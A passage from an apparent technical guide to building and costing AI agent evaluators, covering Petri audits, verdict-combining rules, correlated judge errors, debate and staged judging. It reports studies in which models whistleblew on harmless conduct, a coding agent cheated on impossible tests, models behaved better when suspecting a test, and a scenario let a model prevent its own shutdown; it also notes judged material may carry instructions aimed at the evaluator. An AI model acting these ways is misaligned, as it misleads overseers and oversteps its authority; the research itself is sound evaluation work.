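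Because the auditor builds the situation, researchers can change one detail and see how the target responds. In some scenarios, the target worked for a fictional company and found evidence of wrongdoing. Some models tried to report the company even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that the models may have been following a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm.

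Petri's scores depend on which scenarios the researchers include, so they work better for comparing models than for estimating how often a behaviour occurs in normal use. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the non-profit Meridian Labs took over Petri's development in May 2026, when version 3.0 came out.

### Leading questions and recognisable tests

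An evaluator that creates a situation can accidentally give away the answer. Suppose it is testing whether a parent in a simulated household will protect a child who is reaching for a kitchen knife. If the evaluator shouts that the knife is dangerous, it has already done what the parent should do. In *Online Agent-as-a-Judge*, a separate model checks every move beforehand and rejects this one. The evaluator may say that the child is reaching for the knife, but it must leave the response to the parent. The checker also discourages hypothetical questions, because what a character says it would do may differ from what it does.

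Language models can also notice that they are being tested and behave better than usual, which would make them look safer than they are. To make this less likely, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) uses scenarios rewritten with more concrete detail and a second model that checks the auditor's messages and sends back any that seem implausible. Together, these changes produced a median 47% drop in how often Claude models said they were being tested. This measure counts only suspicions that a model states.

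To make the scenarios more natural, the researchers placed opportunities for bad behaviour later in the conversation and surrounded them with routine material. As a side effect, some models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because they missed the opportunities. A lower score can therefore mean that a model didn't notice the opportunity, in which case the test didn't measure how it would have acted if it had.

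*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and code to build on, so that it had less to invent. A model then read pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and chose which it thought was real. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the audit half the time. The real materials raised the share of pairs in which it chose the audit from 4.6% to 32.8% in scenarios that tempted a coding agent to cheat on an impossible test.

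The more realistic audits did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. Suspecting an audit may have had little effect on its behaviour, or the audits may still have been too easy to recognise.

Some situations look like tests however realistic the details are. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, adding the real materials alone left the figure near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and doing both raised it to 19.3%. The same model was more suspicious of genuine conversations when they contained harmful requests, so an auditor probably can't remove all suspicion from a dangerous scenario.

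### Setting up the evaluator safely

An evaluator that can run code and press buttons can also cause damage. It should work on a copy of the environment, and the developer should restore that copy before each evaluation. Otherwise, the evaluator could cancel a real booking by mistake, and the next evaluator may blame the agent for the cancellation. The developer can make this copy by replaying the agent's recorded actions in a fresh environment, as *AJ-Bench* does.

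Many checks need only read-only access. An evaluator that looks up a booking does not need permission to change it. The tools for inspecting the simulated household are also read-only, and the evaluator can affect the household only through what its own character says and does.

You et al. recommend limits on tools and outside actions, clear stopping rules and a way to pass unresolved cases to a person. A coding evaluator, for example, could run in a container that holds no passwords, cannot reach the company's other systems and shuts down after a set time. It also helps to divide the tools among sub-agents, since the one that runs submitted code rarely needs the open web and the one that reads web pages doesn't need to run code.

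The evaluator must treat everything it judges as data, never as instructions. A report, file or web page may contain text addressed to the evaluator, and the language model may act on it. Developers can mark the judged material and keep it separate from the rubric, but this works only if the model ignores instructions in that material. Developers should enforce the most important limits in ordinary software, where they still hold if the model is misled.

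## Combining the findings into a verdict

After an agent evaluator finishes its checks, it needs a rule to turn the findings into one verdict. Different rules can give different verdicts on the same findings. For example, a report that meets nine of ten criteria fails if the rule requires all ten, but scores 90% if the rule takes the average.

### Requiring every criterion or only most

The strictest rule passes an item only if it passes every check. This suits criteria that are all essential, but one false fail is then enough to reject a good item. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria, and the evaluator wrongly fails each one 5% of the time. If these errors are independent, the chance that a perfect item passes is

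$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

so the evaluator rejects four perfect items in ten. Now suppose an item has one fault, which the evaluator catches 90% of the time. The item passes only if the evaluator misses the fault and makes no mistake on the other nine criteria. The chance of that is $0.10 \times 0.95^9 \approx 0.063$, or about 6%.

A weighted sum is more forgiving. Each criterion $i$ has a weight $w_i$, each finding $f_i$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the item passes if its share of the total weight reaches a threshold $\tau$:

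$$\frac{\sum_i w_i f_i}{\sum_i w_i} \geq \tau$$

The table applies several rules to the same two items, with the same error rates.

| Rule | Perfect item passes | Item with one fault passes |
|---|---|---|
| All ten criteria | 60% | 6% |
| At least nine of ten, equal weights | 91% | 66% |
| At least eight of ten, equal weights | 99% | 94% |
| One criterion weighs 3, nine weigh 1; at least 10 points of 12 | 94% | 10% if the fault is in the heavy criterion, 90% if not |

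With equal weights, a lower threshold lets perfect items pass despite false fails, but it also passes most faulty items, because an item can lose the point for its fault and still pass. Unequal weights avoid this for the most serious fault. An item that fails the heavily weighted criterion has at most 9 points, so it can't pass, while an item with one or two false fails on other criteria still can. The developer has to know which faults are serious before setting the weights.

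For 95% of perfect items to pass under the strict rule, the evaluator can wrongly fail each criterion only about 0.5% of the time. These figures assume independent errors. If one misunderstanding makes the evaluator fail several criteria at once, its mistakes affect fewer items, and more than 60% of perfect items pass.

### Trees with critical criteria

*Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark from Ohio State University and Amazon, combines a strict rule with averaging. It has 130 web research tasks, such as finding several pieces of furniture within a budget. Each task has its own evaluator, a script that extracts claims and links from an answer and has a language model compare them with the cited pages. The criteria for a task form a tree with 34 leaves on average, each of which passes or fails.

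Every criterion in the tree is either critical or non-critical. If $K(v)$ is the set of critical criteria directly below a node $v$, and $N(v)$ is the set of non-critical ones, the node's score is

$$s(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any } u \in K(v) \text{ has } s(u) < 1 \\ \dfrac{1}{|N(v)|} \sum_{u \in N(v)} s(u) & \text{if all of } K(v) \text{ score 1 and } |N(v)| > 0 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

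Failing a critical criterion sets the node above it to 0, but passing it earns no credit unless all of that node's criteria are critical. Some criteria also come in a sequence. If a task asks for a paper and then for its first author's email address, an answer with the wrong paper gets no credit for the address.

The short Foundayo report from the section on splitting was for a client who wanted at most 100 words on how well the drug would sell and whether insurers would pay for it. Suppose the evaluator finds two true, well-sourced claims in the report, a wrong approval date and a forecast that doesn't follow from the evidence.

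| Part of the report | Kind | Finding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 100 words | Critical | Pass | 1 |
| **Sales** | Non-critical | Average of the next four rows | 0.5 |
| Approval date | Non-critical | Fail | 0 |
| Share of prescriptions | Non-critical | True and sourced (both critical) | 1 |
| Price comparison | Non-critical | True and sourced (both critical) | 1 |
| Forecast | Non-critical | Fail | 0 |
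| **Insurers** | Non-critical | Fail: the report doesn't mention them | 0 |
| **Whole report** | | (0.5 + 0) / 2 | 0.25 |

The report passes five of the eight checks, so a plain average would give it 62.5%. The tree gives it 25%, mainly because half of the client's request was about insurers. If the developer had marked the approval date check as critical, the sales section and the whole report would both score 0.

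The benchmark reports both the average score and the share of answers with a perfect score. OpenAI's Deep Research, the best system tested, had an average score of 54%, and 28% of its answers were perfect. The choice of measure can also change the ranking. Perplexity's Deep Research was slightly ahead of Grok DeepSearch on average score (42% against 40%) and slightly behind on perfect answers (15% against 18%), though both gaps are within the variation between runs.

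To validate the evaluators, a person who had not helped build them repeated 720 of their checks, on 30 answers to 15 tasks. The person and the evaluators disagreed 35 times. An experienced developer of the evaluators reviewed those cases with the person and attributed 27 of them to human error. In three of the other eight, the model had been too strict or too lenient. In four, it couldn't see text in a collapsed section of a web page, and in one, the sources contradicted each other. *Mind2Web 2* leaves out that last case, counts seven errors and reports that 99.03% of checks were correct.

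The 99.03% figure is probably too high. The raw agreement between the person and the evaluator was 95.1%, and the developer reviewed only the disagreements, so mistakes they both made went uncounted. Even at 99.03% per check, an evaluator with independent errors would get all 34 leaves of an average tree right only about 72% of the time. An error on a minor leaf may barely change the score, though.

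### Why extra judges help less than expected

Another way to reduce errors is to put the same question to several judges and take the majority verdict. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least three of them are right is

$$0.8^5 + 5(0.8^4)(0.2) + 10(0.8^3)(0.2^2) \approx 0.94$$

But language models often make the same mistakes. Let $r$ be the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both judges always err on the same items. Then $n$ judges are worth about

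$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent ones. At $r = 0.5$, five judges count as 1.7. However many more the developer adds, the effective number can't exceed $1/r$, which is 2 in this case.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) uses a model that predicts the accuracy of a majority vote from this correlation. The model gives each item its own probability of a correct vote, so that some items mislead nearly every judge. For five judges with 80% accuracy and $r = 0.5$, it predicts a majority accuracy of 82%, compared with 94% if the votes were independent. When Yang and colleagues ran one judge several times and took a vote, the model's predictions were within 2 points of the measured accuracy. On one test set, the correlation between runs was 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models, so repeating the same judge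 added very little.

Mixing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and other tasks. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even across companies.

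In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the effect on a panel of nine models from seven developers, using four tests. Three involved reasoning about short texts, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and 100 people had labelled each item. The fourth was RewardBench, which consists of pairs of answers.

| Test | Effective number of judges | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
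|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the average correlation between judges was 0.39, and the three most similar pairs each consisted of judges from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges barely improved the panel's accuracy, because weighting can't correct a mistake that most of the judges share.

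Panels may still be useful despite these results, because a developer without reference labels can't know which single judge is best, and a panel offers some protection against picking a bad one. Many of the MNLI items were also ambiguous, so some answers counted as errors were defensible readings. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain the results, since the panel still counted as only 2.67 judges on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

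A different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, a different type of grading model, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. Checking for contradictions can also miss shared errors, because a shared error that is internally consistent leaves no contradiction to find (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026).

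Sub-agents can share bad sources as well as biases, as when SAFE's five searches all returned the same misleading line. To check the approval date, one sub-agent could read the FDA's list and another could read the manufacturer's announcement. Using separate sources seems more likely to make errors independent than using models from different companies, but none of these studies tested that.

### Debate and final judges

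In a debate, the judges read one another's reasons and can change their minds before the evaluator counts their votes. In *ChatEval*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023) had two judges with different roles discuss a pair of answers for two rounds. On 80 questions, agreement with people rose from 53.8% to 60.0% for ChatGPT (five questions) and from 61.3% to 63.8% for GPT-4 (two questions). When both judges had the same role, the debate did not effectively improve on a single judge.

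The comparison was with one judge, so the improvement could have come from having a second opinion rather than from the discussion. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the two effects. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks, and the study compared a vote on their first answers with a vote after debate. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | One agent | Best form of debate | Vote without debate |
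|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason. In their model, an agent treats each answer it receives as evidence. Suppose its current belief is equivalent to six right answers and four wrong ones, or 60% right. It then receives answers from five agents that are also right 60% of the time, so on average three are right and two are wrong. Its belief becomes 9 out of 15, still 60%. A round of debate can move the agent's belief either way, but the expected change is zero.

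The proof assumes that a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. Debate should help if good arguments do tend to win. The experiment also provides limited evidence about evaluators, because only one of the seven benchmarks involved judging other people's preferences, and every method performed close to chance on it.

More recent results are similar. In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026), debates among seven agents that ended in a majority vote produced 4.5 to 6 times as much text as one agent working alone. Accuracy rose by about 2 points on one set of questions, hardly changed on another, and fell by 2 to 3 points on the remaining two.

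Debate can also lead a judge who is right to give up the correct answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave panels of judges a dispute about a scientific or technological development. They instructed some judges to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer in 25% of cases, compared with 8% for the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%. The consensus requirement lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%, while panels that simply voted reached 54%. All three accuracy figures are low because some judges were told to start from false beliefs.

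In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges did not give way mainly to better arguments. Minority judges who were right abandoned the right answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong adopted it only 8.6% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models with different personas, where minority judges abandoned the right answer 11.1% of the time and adopted it 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised the average accuracy of judges in these mixed panels from 58% to 64%. This is the best evidence here for debate among judges, but Carro and colleagues did not test plain voting on mixed panels, so a vote might have done as well.

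A developer can instead give the decision to a final judge, a model that reads all the findings. In *Judging with Many Minds* (2025), this judge either picks the best of several judgements or writes a new one based on them. A final judge can detect that two findings concern different years, which a vote count would miss. It can also overlook a decisive finding or favor a well-written one that is wrong. It is therefore safer to use ordinary software for any rule the developer can state exactly, and a final judge only for conflicts the rule doesn't cover.

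### How MagicSchool reduced false alarms

MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools serve millions of teachers, uses 21 evaluators that each look for one kind of failure, such as excessive praise or a factual error. A fail verdict, or flag, sends the case to an analyst. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) report in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* that most of the flags were false alarms. A second model re-examined 140,000 flags and could not confirm the problem in 94% of them.

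The company made three changes:

- **Unanimous panels:** most evaluators now run the same judge three to five times and raise a flag only if every run fails the case. The software stops at the first pass, so most cases need only about one call. It records split verdicts in a separate "minority report".
- **New judge models:** the team chose a model for each evaluator.
- **Softer rubrics:** the old rubric on praise could fail a response for three flattering phrases. The new one also requires the flattery to be unmistakable and to dominate the response.

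On 2,482 synthetic test cases, total flags fell from 4,002 to 88 while correct flags rose from 24 to 43, so precision increased from 0.6% to 48.9%. The evaluators also caught all 570 examples in a separate set of severe failures.

The figures warrant caution because the team tuned the evaluators on the same 2,482 cases, and checked the old flags partly with fixed rules but the new ones entirely by hand. The severe failures were designed to be obvious, so catching them all is little evidence that the evaluators would catch subtler ones.

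The panels were probably not the main cause of the improvement. In an early test on three evaluators, going from one run to three with the same rubric cut flags by about 40%. If false alarms were independent and occurred in 2% of cases, three runs would have removed almost all of them, since $0.02^3$ is less than one in 100,000. The runs must have repeated many of the same mistakes. Five evaluators still use a single run, and one went from flagging 11% of cases to none. Rohlfs and colleagues also think the rubric changes mattered most, although they did not test each change separately.

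Requiring unanimity also makes real failures easier to miss. A judge that catches a fault 90% of the time would catch it in all three independent runs only 73% of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues accept this because the flags only guide later product changes and other software handles immediate safety. They say the rule would not suit a system that decides what students see.

### Conflicting and missing findings

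When two findings conflict, the evaluator should first check whether they concern the same thing. Two different figures for the drug Foundayo's share of prescriptions can both be right if they cover different patients. If the conflict is real, the evaluator can favor the source closest to the facts, such as the FDA's list over a news report.

The rubric should also state what a source has to prove. In the conflicting case from *Mind2Web 2*, an answer gave the year as 2016 and cited two pages, one with 2016 and one with 2017. The person failed the answer, but the evaluator passed it because the benchmark requires only one supporting source. That rule is reasonable for checking whether an answer has a citation, but it doesn't establish which year is right.

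The software should record a missing finding as "not enough evidence". In the four cases with collapsed web pages, the evaluator lacked the text it needed, so it had no basis for a fail. Defaulting to one answer can also distort results. In a debate experiment by Yang and colleagues, the software recorded a vote for answer A whenever it could not read a judge's first verdict. Some pairs of judges seemed to gain about 30 points of accuracy from debating, but the researchers could not tell how much of the gain was real because they had not logged these failures.

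The combining rule has to handle criteria that pass, fail or have a missing finding. If every criterion is essential, a single fail fails the item, and an item with no fails but a missing finding gets "not enough evidence". For a weighted sum, the evaluator can find the lowest and highest possible scores by counting the missing findings first as fails and then as passes. Suppose there are ten criteria worth one point each, and an item needs eight points to pass. An item with seven passes, one fail and two missing findings scores between 7 and 9, so the verdict is undecided. An item with eight passes and two missing findings passes either way. Missing findings should stay in the total, because otherwise a report could raise its score by making claims that nobody can check.

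An evaluator can also abstain when its judges disagree. On Kohli's MNLI items, the panel was right 91% of the time when all nine judges agreed and 63% of the time when they didn't, so disagreement is a useful warning. But all nine agreed on only 319 of the 1,000 items, which would leave a person to judge the other 681.

When Carro and colleagues kept only the verdicts that human judges gave with at least 85% confidence, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, but only 28% of the verdicts remained. A developer who lets an evaluator abstain should therefore report both how often it reaches a verdict and how often those verdicts are right.

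## Estimating and limiting the cost

A developer can estimate what an agent evaluator will cost by adding up what each check uses. For one item, the expected cost is

$$C = n(m + t + e) + g + qh$$

Here $n$ is the number of checks. Each check costs $m$ for model tokens, $t$ for tool charges and $e$ for setting up an environment, such as a fresh copy of a database. Combining the findings costs $g$. People review a share $q$ of the items, at $h$ per item. For $N$ items, the total is $NC + F$, where $C$ is the cost per item and $F$ is the fixed cost of writing the rubric and labelling test items.

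Model providers charge separately for input and output tokens, so calculating $m$ requires both counts. *SP^2DPO* (2026) also multiplies its estimate by a factor to account for failed calls that have to be rerun.

Suppose an evaluator makes ten checks, and for each one it reads 50,000 tokens, writes 1,000 and runs three searches. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 2 USD per million tokens read and 10 USD per million written, and *FineVerify* (2026) gives a price of 0.01 USD per search. At these prices, each check costs 0.10 + 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.14 USD. If combining the findings costs another 0.10 USD, the evaluation costs 1.50 USD, excluding any review of it.

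Search prices vary. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a study of fact-checking, assumes 0.025 USD per search, which would raise the example's cost to 1.95 USD. Searches made up about two-thirds of that study's checking costs.

A few long items can also account for most of the cost. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), the shopping agents used an average of 417,000 tokens per session, although the median for a general shopping session was about 146,000. A budget based on a pilot of only typical items would therefore be too low.

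### Delay is a separate cost

Ten independent checks of 12 seconds each can run at the same time and finish in 12 seconds. If each check needs the previous one's result, they take two minutes, and more computers won't help. The fee may be the same in both cases.

In the phone-agent study by Wang and colleagues, delay and token use were only loosely related. With GPT-5-mini, checking one sub-goal at a time used 18,800 tokens per trajectory and took a median of 61 seconds, while reading all the screenshots together used 21,900 tokens but took 19 seconds. The times are rough because they include time spent queuing at the model provider.

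Delay matters most when something is waiting for the verdict. A chat service that moderates messages before showing them can't hold each one for a minute. Another example from You and colleagues is reinforcement learning, in which a model is adjusted based on scores for its attempts. Wang and colleagues trained a phone agent this way for up to 300 steps, with 16 attempts per step. Even if the 16 verdicts in each step ran in parallel, a judge that takes 61 seconds would add about five hours to the training. Their simple baseline, which takes 8 seconds, would add about 41 minutes.

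### What published evaluations cost

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, Scale AI, October 2026) provides the best comparison. It tested five evaluators, all using GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same 100 tasks performed by a personal-assistant agent, with an average of 26 criteria per task. The F1 scores below measure how well each evaluator identified unmet criteria.

| Evaluator | What it can inspect | F1 | Cost per task |
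|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric (fixed context) | Final response | 0.65 | 0.76 USD |
| Agent-as-a-Judge (from the DevAI study) | Files and trajectory | 0.52 | 2.35 USD |
| SAURON (agent) | Files and trajectory | 0.96 | 2.98 USD |
| Gandalf (agent) | Files | 0.92 | 3.88 USD |
| Archipelago | Snapshots before and after the task | 0.92 | 20.58 USD |

Sanayei and colleagues designed SAURON, so independent results would be more convincing. Still, a higher price doesn't guarantee a better verdict. In the table, the DevAI evaluator cost three times as much as the fixed-context judge and did worse. About 30% of the criteria were unmet, so a program that marked every criterion as unmet would score about 0.46, not much lower than the DevAI evaluator. That evaluator was built for programming tasks, and its design evidently did not suit this work.

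An agent can also be cheaper than a fixed-context judge that reads everything. In a second test, the researchers planted faults in other tasks and gave Autorubric the full trajectories, while SAURON fetched only the parts it needed. SAURON cost 0.21 USD per case, compared with 0.26 USD for Autorubric, though SAURON was slower, taking 30 seconds rather than 14. SAURON caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean cases, compared with 84% and 13% for Autorubric.

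Other published costs cover very different work:

- In February 2026, *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) estimated 0.014 USD for a fixed-context judge to grade one turn of a conversation with GPT-4.1. It assumed prices of 3 and 12 USD per million tokens. *DeepFact* (2026) lists the same model at 2 and 8 USD, which would bring the cost down to about 0.009 USD.
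- In June, *FineVerify* reported 0.45 USD per research question with GPT-5-mini. This includes producing up to four candidate answers as well as checking them.
- In September, *VEX-Bench* put the cost of fact-checking one article at over 0.20 USD for articles from the cheapest writing models, using prices for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Writing such an article cost about 0.001 USD, so checking it cost more than 100 times as much.
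- The shopping study, also from September, reported 0.59 USD per session for the judge and a simulated customer together. The judge accounted for only about a quarter of their tokens.

The 2025 figures given earlier range from 0.07 USD for checking a biography with BAFE to 66 USD for grading a PaperBench submission with o3-mini. These figures don't show which evaluator is better value, because the items, models and included costs differ.

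### Making the cheap judge better first

In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (April 2026), Lail and Markham tested ways of improving a fixed-context judge. They used 1,753 questions from the RewardBench 2 benchmark, each with one right answer and three worse ones. The judge scored every answer from 1 to 10 and was counted correct only if the right answer scored higher than the other three. Costs are relative to a single run of GPT-5.4.

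| Judge | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one run | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4, one run, with a one-sentence criterion | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4, average of eight runs | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4, eight runs, with the criterion | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, eight runs, with the criterion | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, eight runs, with the criterion | 85.8% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, eight runs | 71.4% | 0.4 |

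The criterion was a sentence suited to the type of question, such as an instruction to check whether the steps of a mathematical argument are correct, and it cost almost nothing. Small models gained the most from repeated runs, and three runs gave about 70% of the benefit.

Much of the gain from averaging eight scores may come from finer scores, which wouldn't help with a pass-or-fail criterion. A fifth of the single runs ended in ties, which counted as errors, and averaging reduced the ties to 4.5%. If half of the original ties had been resolved correctly, a single run would have scored about 82%. The gain therefore may not contradict the finding that repeating a judge adds little to a majority vote.

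The study also turned off the models' extended reasoning and used short texts. The eight runs cost only five times as much as one because the provider charged for the input once. Running an agent eight times would also repeat its searches and other tool calls.

### Sending only some items on

Staged evaluation starts with a cheap judge, sends the items it is unsure about to a more expensive judge, and leaves the hardest items to people. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) developed a version with a statistical guarantee on how often the accepted verdicts agree with people. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) found that this guarantee can fail when the judge has more than two options, and added a second stage to restore it.

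A cheap judge's confidence can help choose which verdicts to send on only if the judge is less certain when it is wrong. In the phone-agent study, the simple baseline rated its confidence as high for at least 95% of its verdicts, so the rating was useless for this purpose. Lail and Markham instead used the variation between a small model's scores, which predicted errors only slightly better than chance. One of their methods used this variation to decide how many times to run the large model. It reached 74.9% at 1.6 times the baseline cost, while GPT-5.4 mini alone reached 79.2% at 1.2 times.

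Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) had more success in *JEV-as-a-Judge* with Jev, a grading model that returns a probability for each possible verdict without an explanation. Jev cost 0.044 USD per 1,000 judgements, compared with 12.18 USD for GPT-6 Astra. The system accepted Jev's verdict if its probability reached a threshold and otherwise used GPT-6 Astra's. The researchers set the thresholds before scoring the pairs of answers below.

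| Pairs | Sent to GPT-6 | Jev alone | Both stages | GPT-6 alone | Share of GPT-6's fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 25% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 65% | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 67% |
| Two new collections (570) | 74% | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 76% |

The saving shrinks as the items get harder, because Jev sends more of them to the second judge. The threshold also has to suit the material. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the second judge, a threshold chosen on 96 pairs lowered accuracy by 4.8 points on JudgeBench, which supplied only 32 of those pairs. Li and colleagues recommend labelling about 100 local items and choosing the threshold from a cautious estimate of the accuracy loss. In their simulations, this cut the risk of losing more than two points from about 45% to about 5%.

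Their second stage was another fixed-context judge, so the results don't show that confidence can identify items that need an agent, and there is reason to doubt that it can. When three judges, including Jev, had to spot false claims in general answers without reference material, they were right only 54% to 56% of the time, but their average confidence was above 90%. A judge that can't see a booking record may report similarly high confidence. For criteria that depend on outside evidence, it is safer to send every item to the agent.

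### A worked example with a hidden price

Suppose a company has 1,000 items to judge, at invented prices per item of 0.02 USD for a fixed-context judge, 1.50 USD for an agent and 25 USD for a person. The fixed-context judge evaluates every item, 200 items go on to the agent, and 30 end up with people.

| Stage | Items | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-context judge | 1,000 | 20 USD |
| Agent | 200 | 300 USD |
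| People | 30 | 750 USD |
| **Total** | | **1,070 USD** |

Using the agent for everything would cost 1,500 USD, or 2,250 USD with the same 30 human reviews. Using people for everything would cost 25,000 USD. Human review accounts for 70% of the cost of the staged approach, so reducing the share of items people review from 3% to 2% would save almost as much as removing the agent.

The fixed cost can be larger than all of this. If people label 100 test items at the same price, that adds 2,500 USD, which is 2.50 USD per item when spread over 1,000 evaluated items, or 2.5 cents when spread over 100,000.

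The drawback is that nobody rechecks the 800 items that the first judge settles alone. If it is wrong on 5% of them, 40 errors go unnoticed. That error rate is plausible. Of the verdicts that Li and colleagues' system would accept at a threshold of 0.9, 1.8% were wrong on RewardBench and 5.7% were wrong on JudgeBench.

Sending the 800 items to the agent as well would cost 1,200 USD, or 30 USD per error found if it caught all 40, and more if it missed some. Staging therefore makes sense for errors that do less than 30 USD of damage, such as a slightly wrong score in an internal test, but not if one of the 40 could be a wrong drug dose. The company can estimate its own error rate by having the agent or people check a random sample of the 800.

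### Savings that leave the verdict alone

Caching is the safest way to reduce costs. An agent rereads its earlier steps each time it acts, and providers charge much less for text they have recently processed. In *TreasuryQA Bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 cost an average of 1.56 USD per attempt at a question, compared with about 10 USD if every token read had been charged at full price. *VeriTrace* (2026) estimates that caching would cut the input costs of its research system by 50 to 80%. Neither system is an evaluator, but evaluators reread their earlier steps in the same way. Saving the contents of a web page for later evaluations is riskier, because the page may change.

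Checks can also share evidence. SAURON groups criteria that probably rely on the same records, then gives each criterion its own verdict. Sanayei and colleagues tested this and several other choices on 860 criteria.

| Choice in SAURON | Effect on cost | Effect on F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate related criteria together, not separately | 39% lower | 0.01 higher |
| Fetch parts of the trajectory instead of reading it all | 67% lower | 0.01 lower |
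| Stop checking claims against their sources | 40% lower | 0.03 lower |
| Ignore the trajectory | No change | 0.15 lower |

An evaluator can safely stop after a critical failure when, under the rule for combining results, the remaining checks can't change the verdict. If a report must have at most 100 words and has 300, it fails whatever a search finds, so the evaluator should count the words first. Stopping early means the developer doesn't get the findings from the remaining checks, which matters if the writer needs a full list of faults. The evaluation also ends early if the evaluator fails the report on the critical criterion by mistake, but running the remaining checks wouldn't have corrected the verdict.

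### Savings that can change the verdict

A smaller model may reach different verdicts, though not always worse ones. When Sanayei and colleagues switched SAURON from GPT-5.6 Sol to the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra on a test of finding errors in 148 trajectories, the cost fell from 841 to 202 USD. On the larger part of the test, its F1 for identifying types of error fell only from 0.53 to 0.51. With Terra, SAURON still beat the other two evaluators running on Sol. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tested fixed-context judges on research agents' work, found that more expensive settings usually caught more errors, but GPT-5-mini detected 43.5% of the faults planted in reports, compared with 38.0% for GPT-5.4.

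Using a smaller model for part of the work can also reduce the cost. *DeepFact*'s evaluator uses GPT-4.1 mini to summarise documents before GPT-4.1, which costs five times as much, checks the claims. The summaries must keep the details needed to check the claims, because the larger model can't recover what they leave out.

Limiting the number of turns saves money on the hardest items, which often need more evidence. The *AJ-Bench* results improved when the evaluator had more turns. In SAURON, any criterion still undecided when the budget runs out counts as unmet, so a tighter budget could make good work look worse. If the software records these cases as "not enough evidence" instead, the developer can count them and see whether the limit is too low.

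## Finding out whether the written reasoning explains the verdict

An agent evaluator leaves a record of its plan, tool calls, findings and reasoning. People call such evaluators transparent because anyone can read this record, but the word "transparent" covers three different properties:

- The record is complete. It contains everything the evaluator received and did, including searches that found nothing.
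- The evidence supports each finding.
- The findings caused the verdict, so the evaluator would have decided differently if it had found something else.

A record can be complete and well supported even though something other than the findings decided the verdict. Suppose an evaluator judges a market report on Foundayo, and its prompt includes the line "Author: summer intern". This invented record lists everything it did:

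| Step | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Open the FDA's list | The list gives 1 April 2026; the report gives 1 May | Wrong date |
| Open the price lists | Foundayo costs less than both injections, as the report states | Correct |
| Count the words | 82, with a limit of 100 | Pass |
| Decide | | Fail, because the approval date is wrong |

The line about the intern decided the verdict, even though the verdict looks well founded. Nobody could have learned this by reading the original record. When the developer deletes the line and repeats the last step, the evaluator passes the report and calls the date a minor slip. When the developer restores the line and corrects the date, the evaluator still fails the report, now for having too few sources.

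This can happen because a language model made the final decision and could read the whole prompt. If ordinary software instead combines the findings by a fixed rule, the findings determine the verdict. The developer still has to check whether the evidence determined each finding, because a model made those smaller judgements.

### Are agent evaluators easier to inspect?

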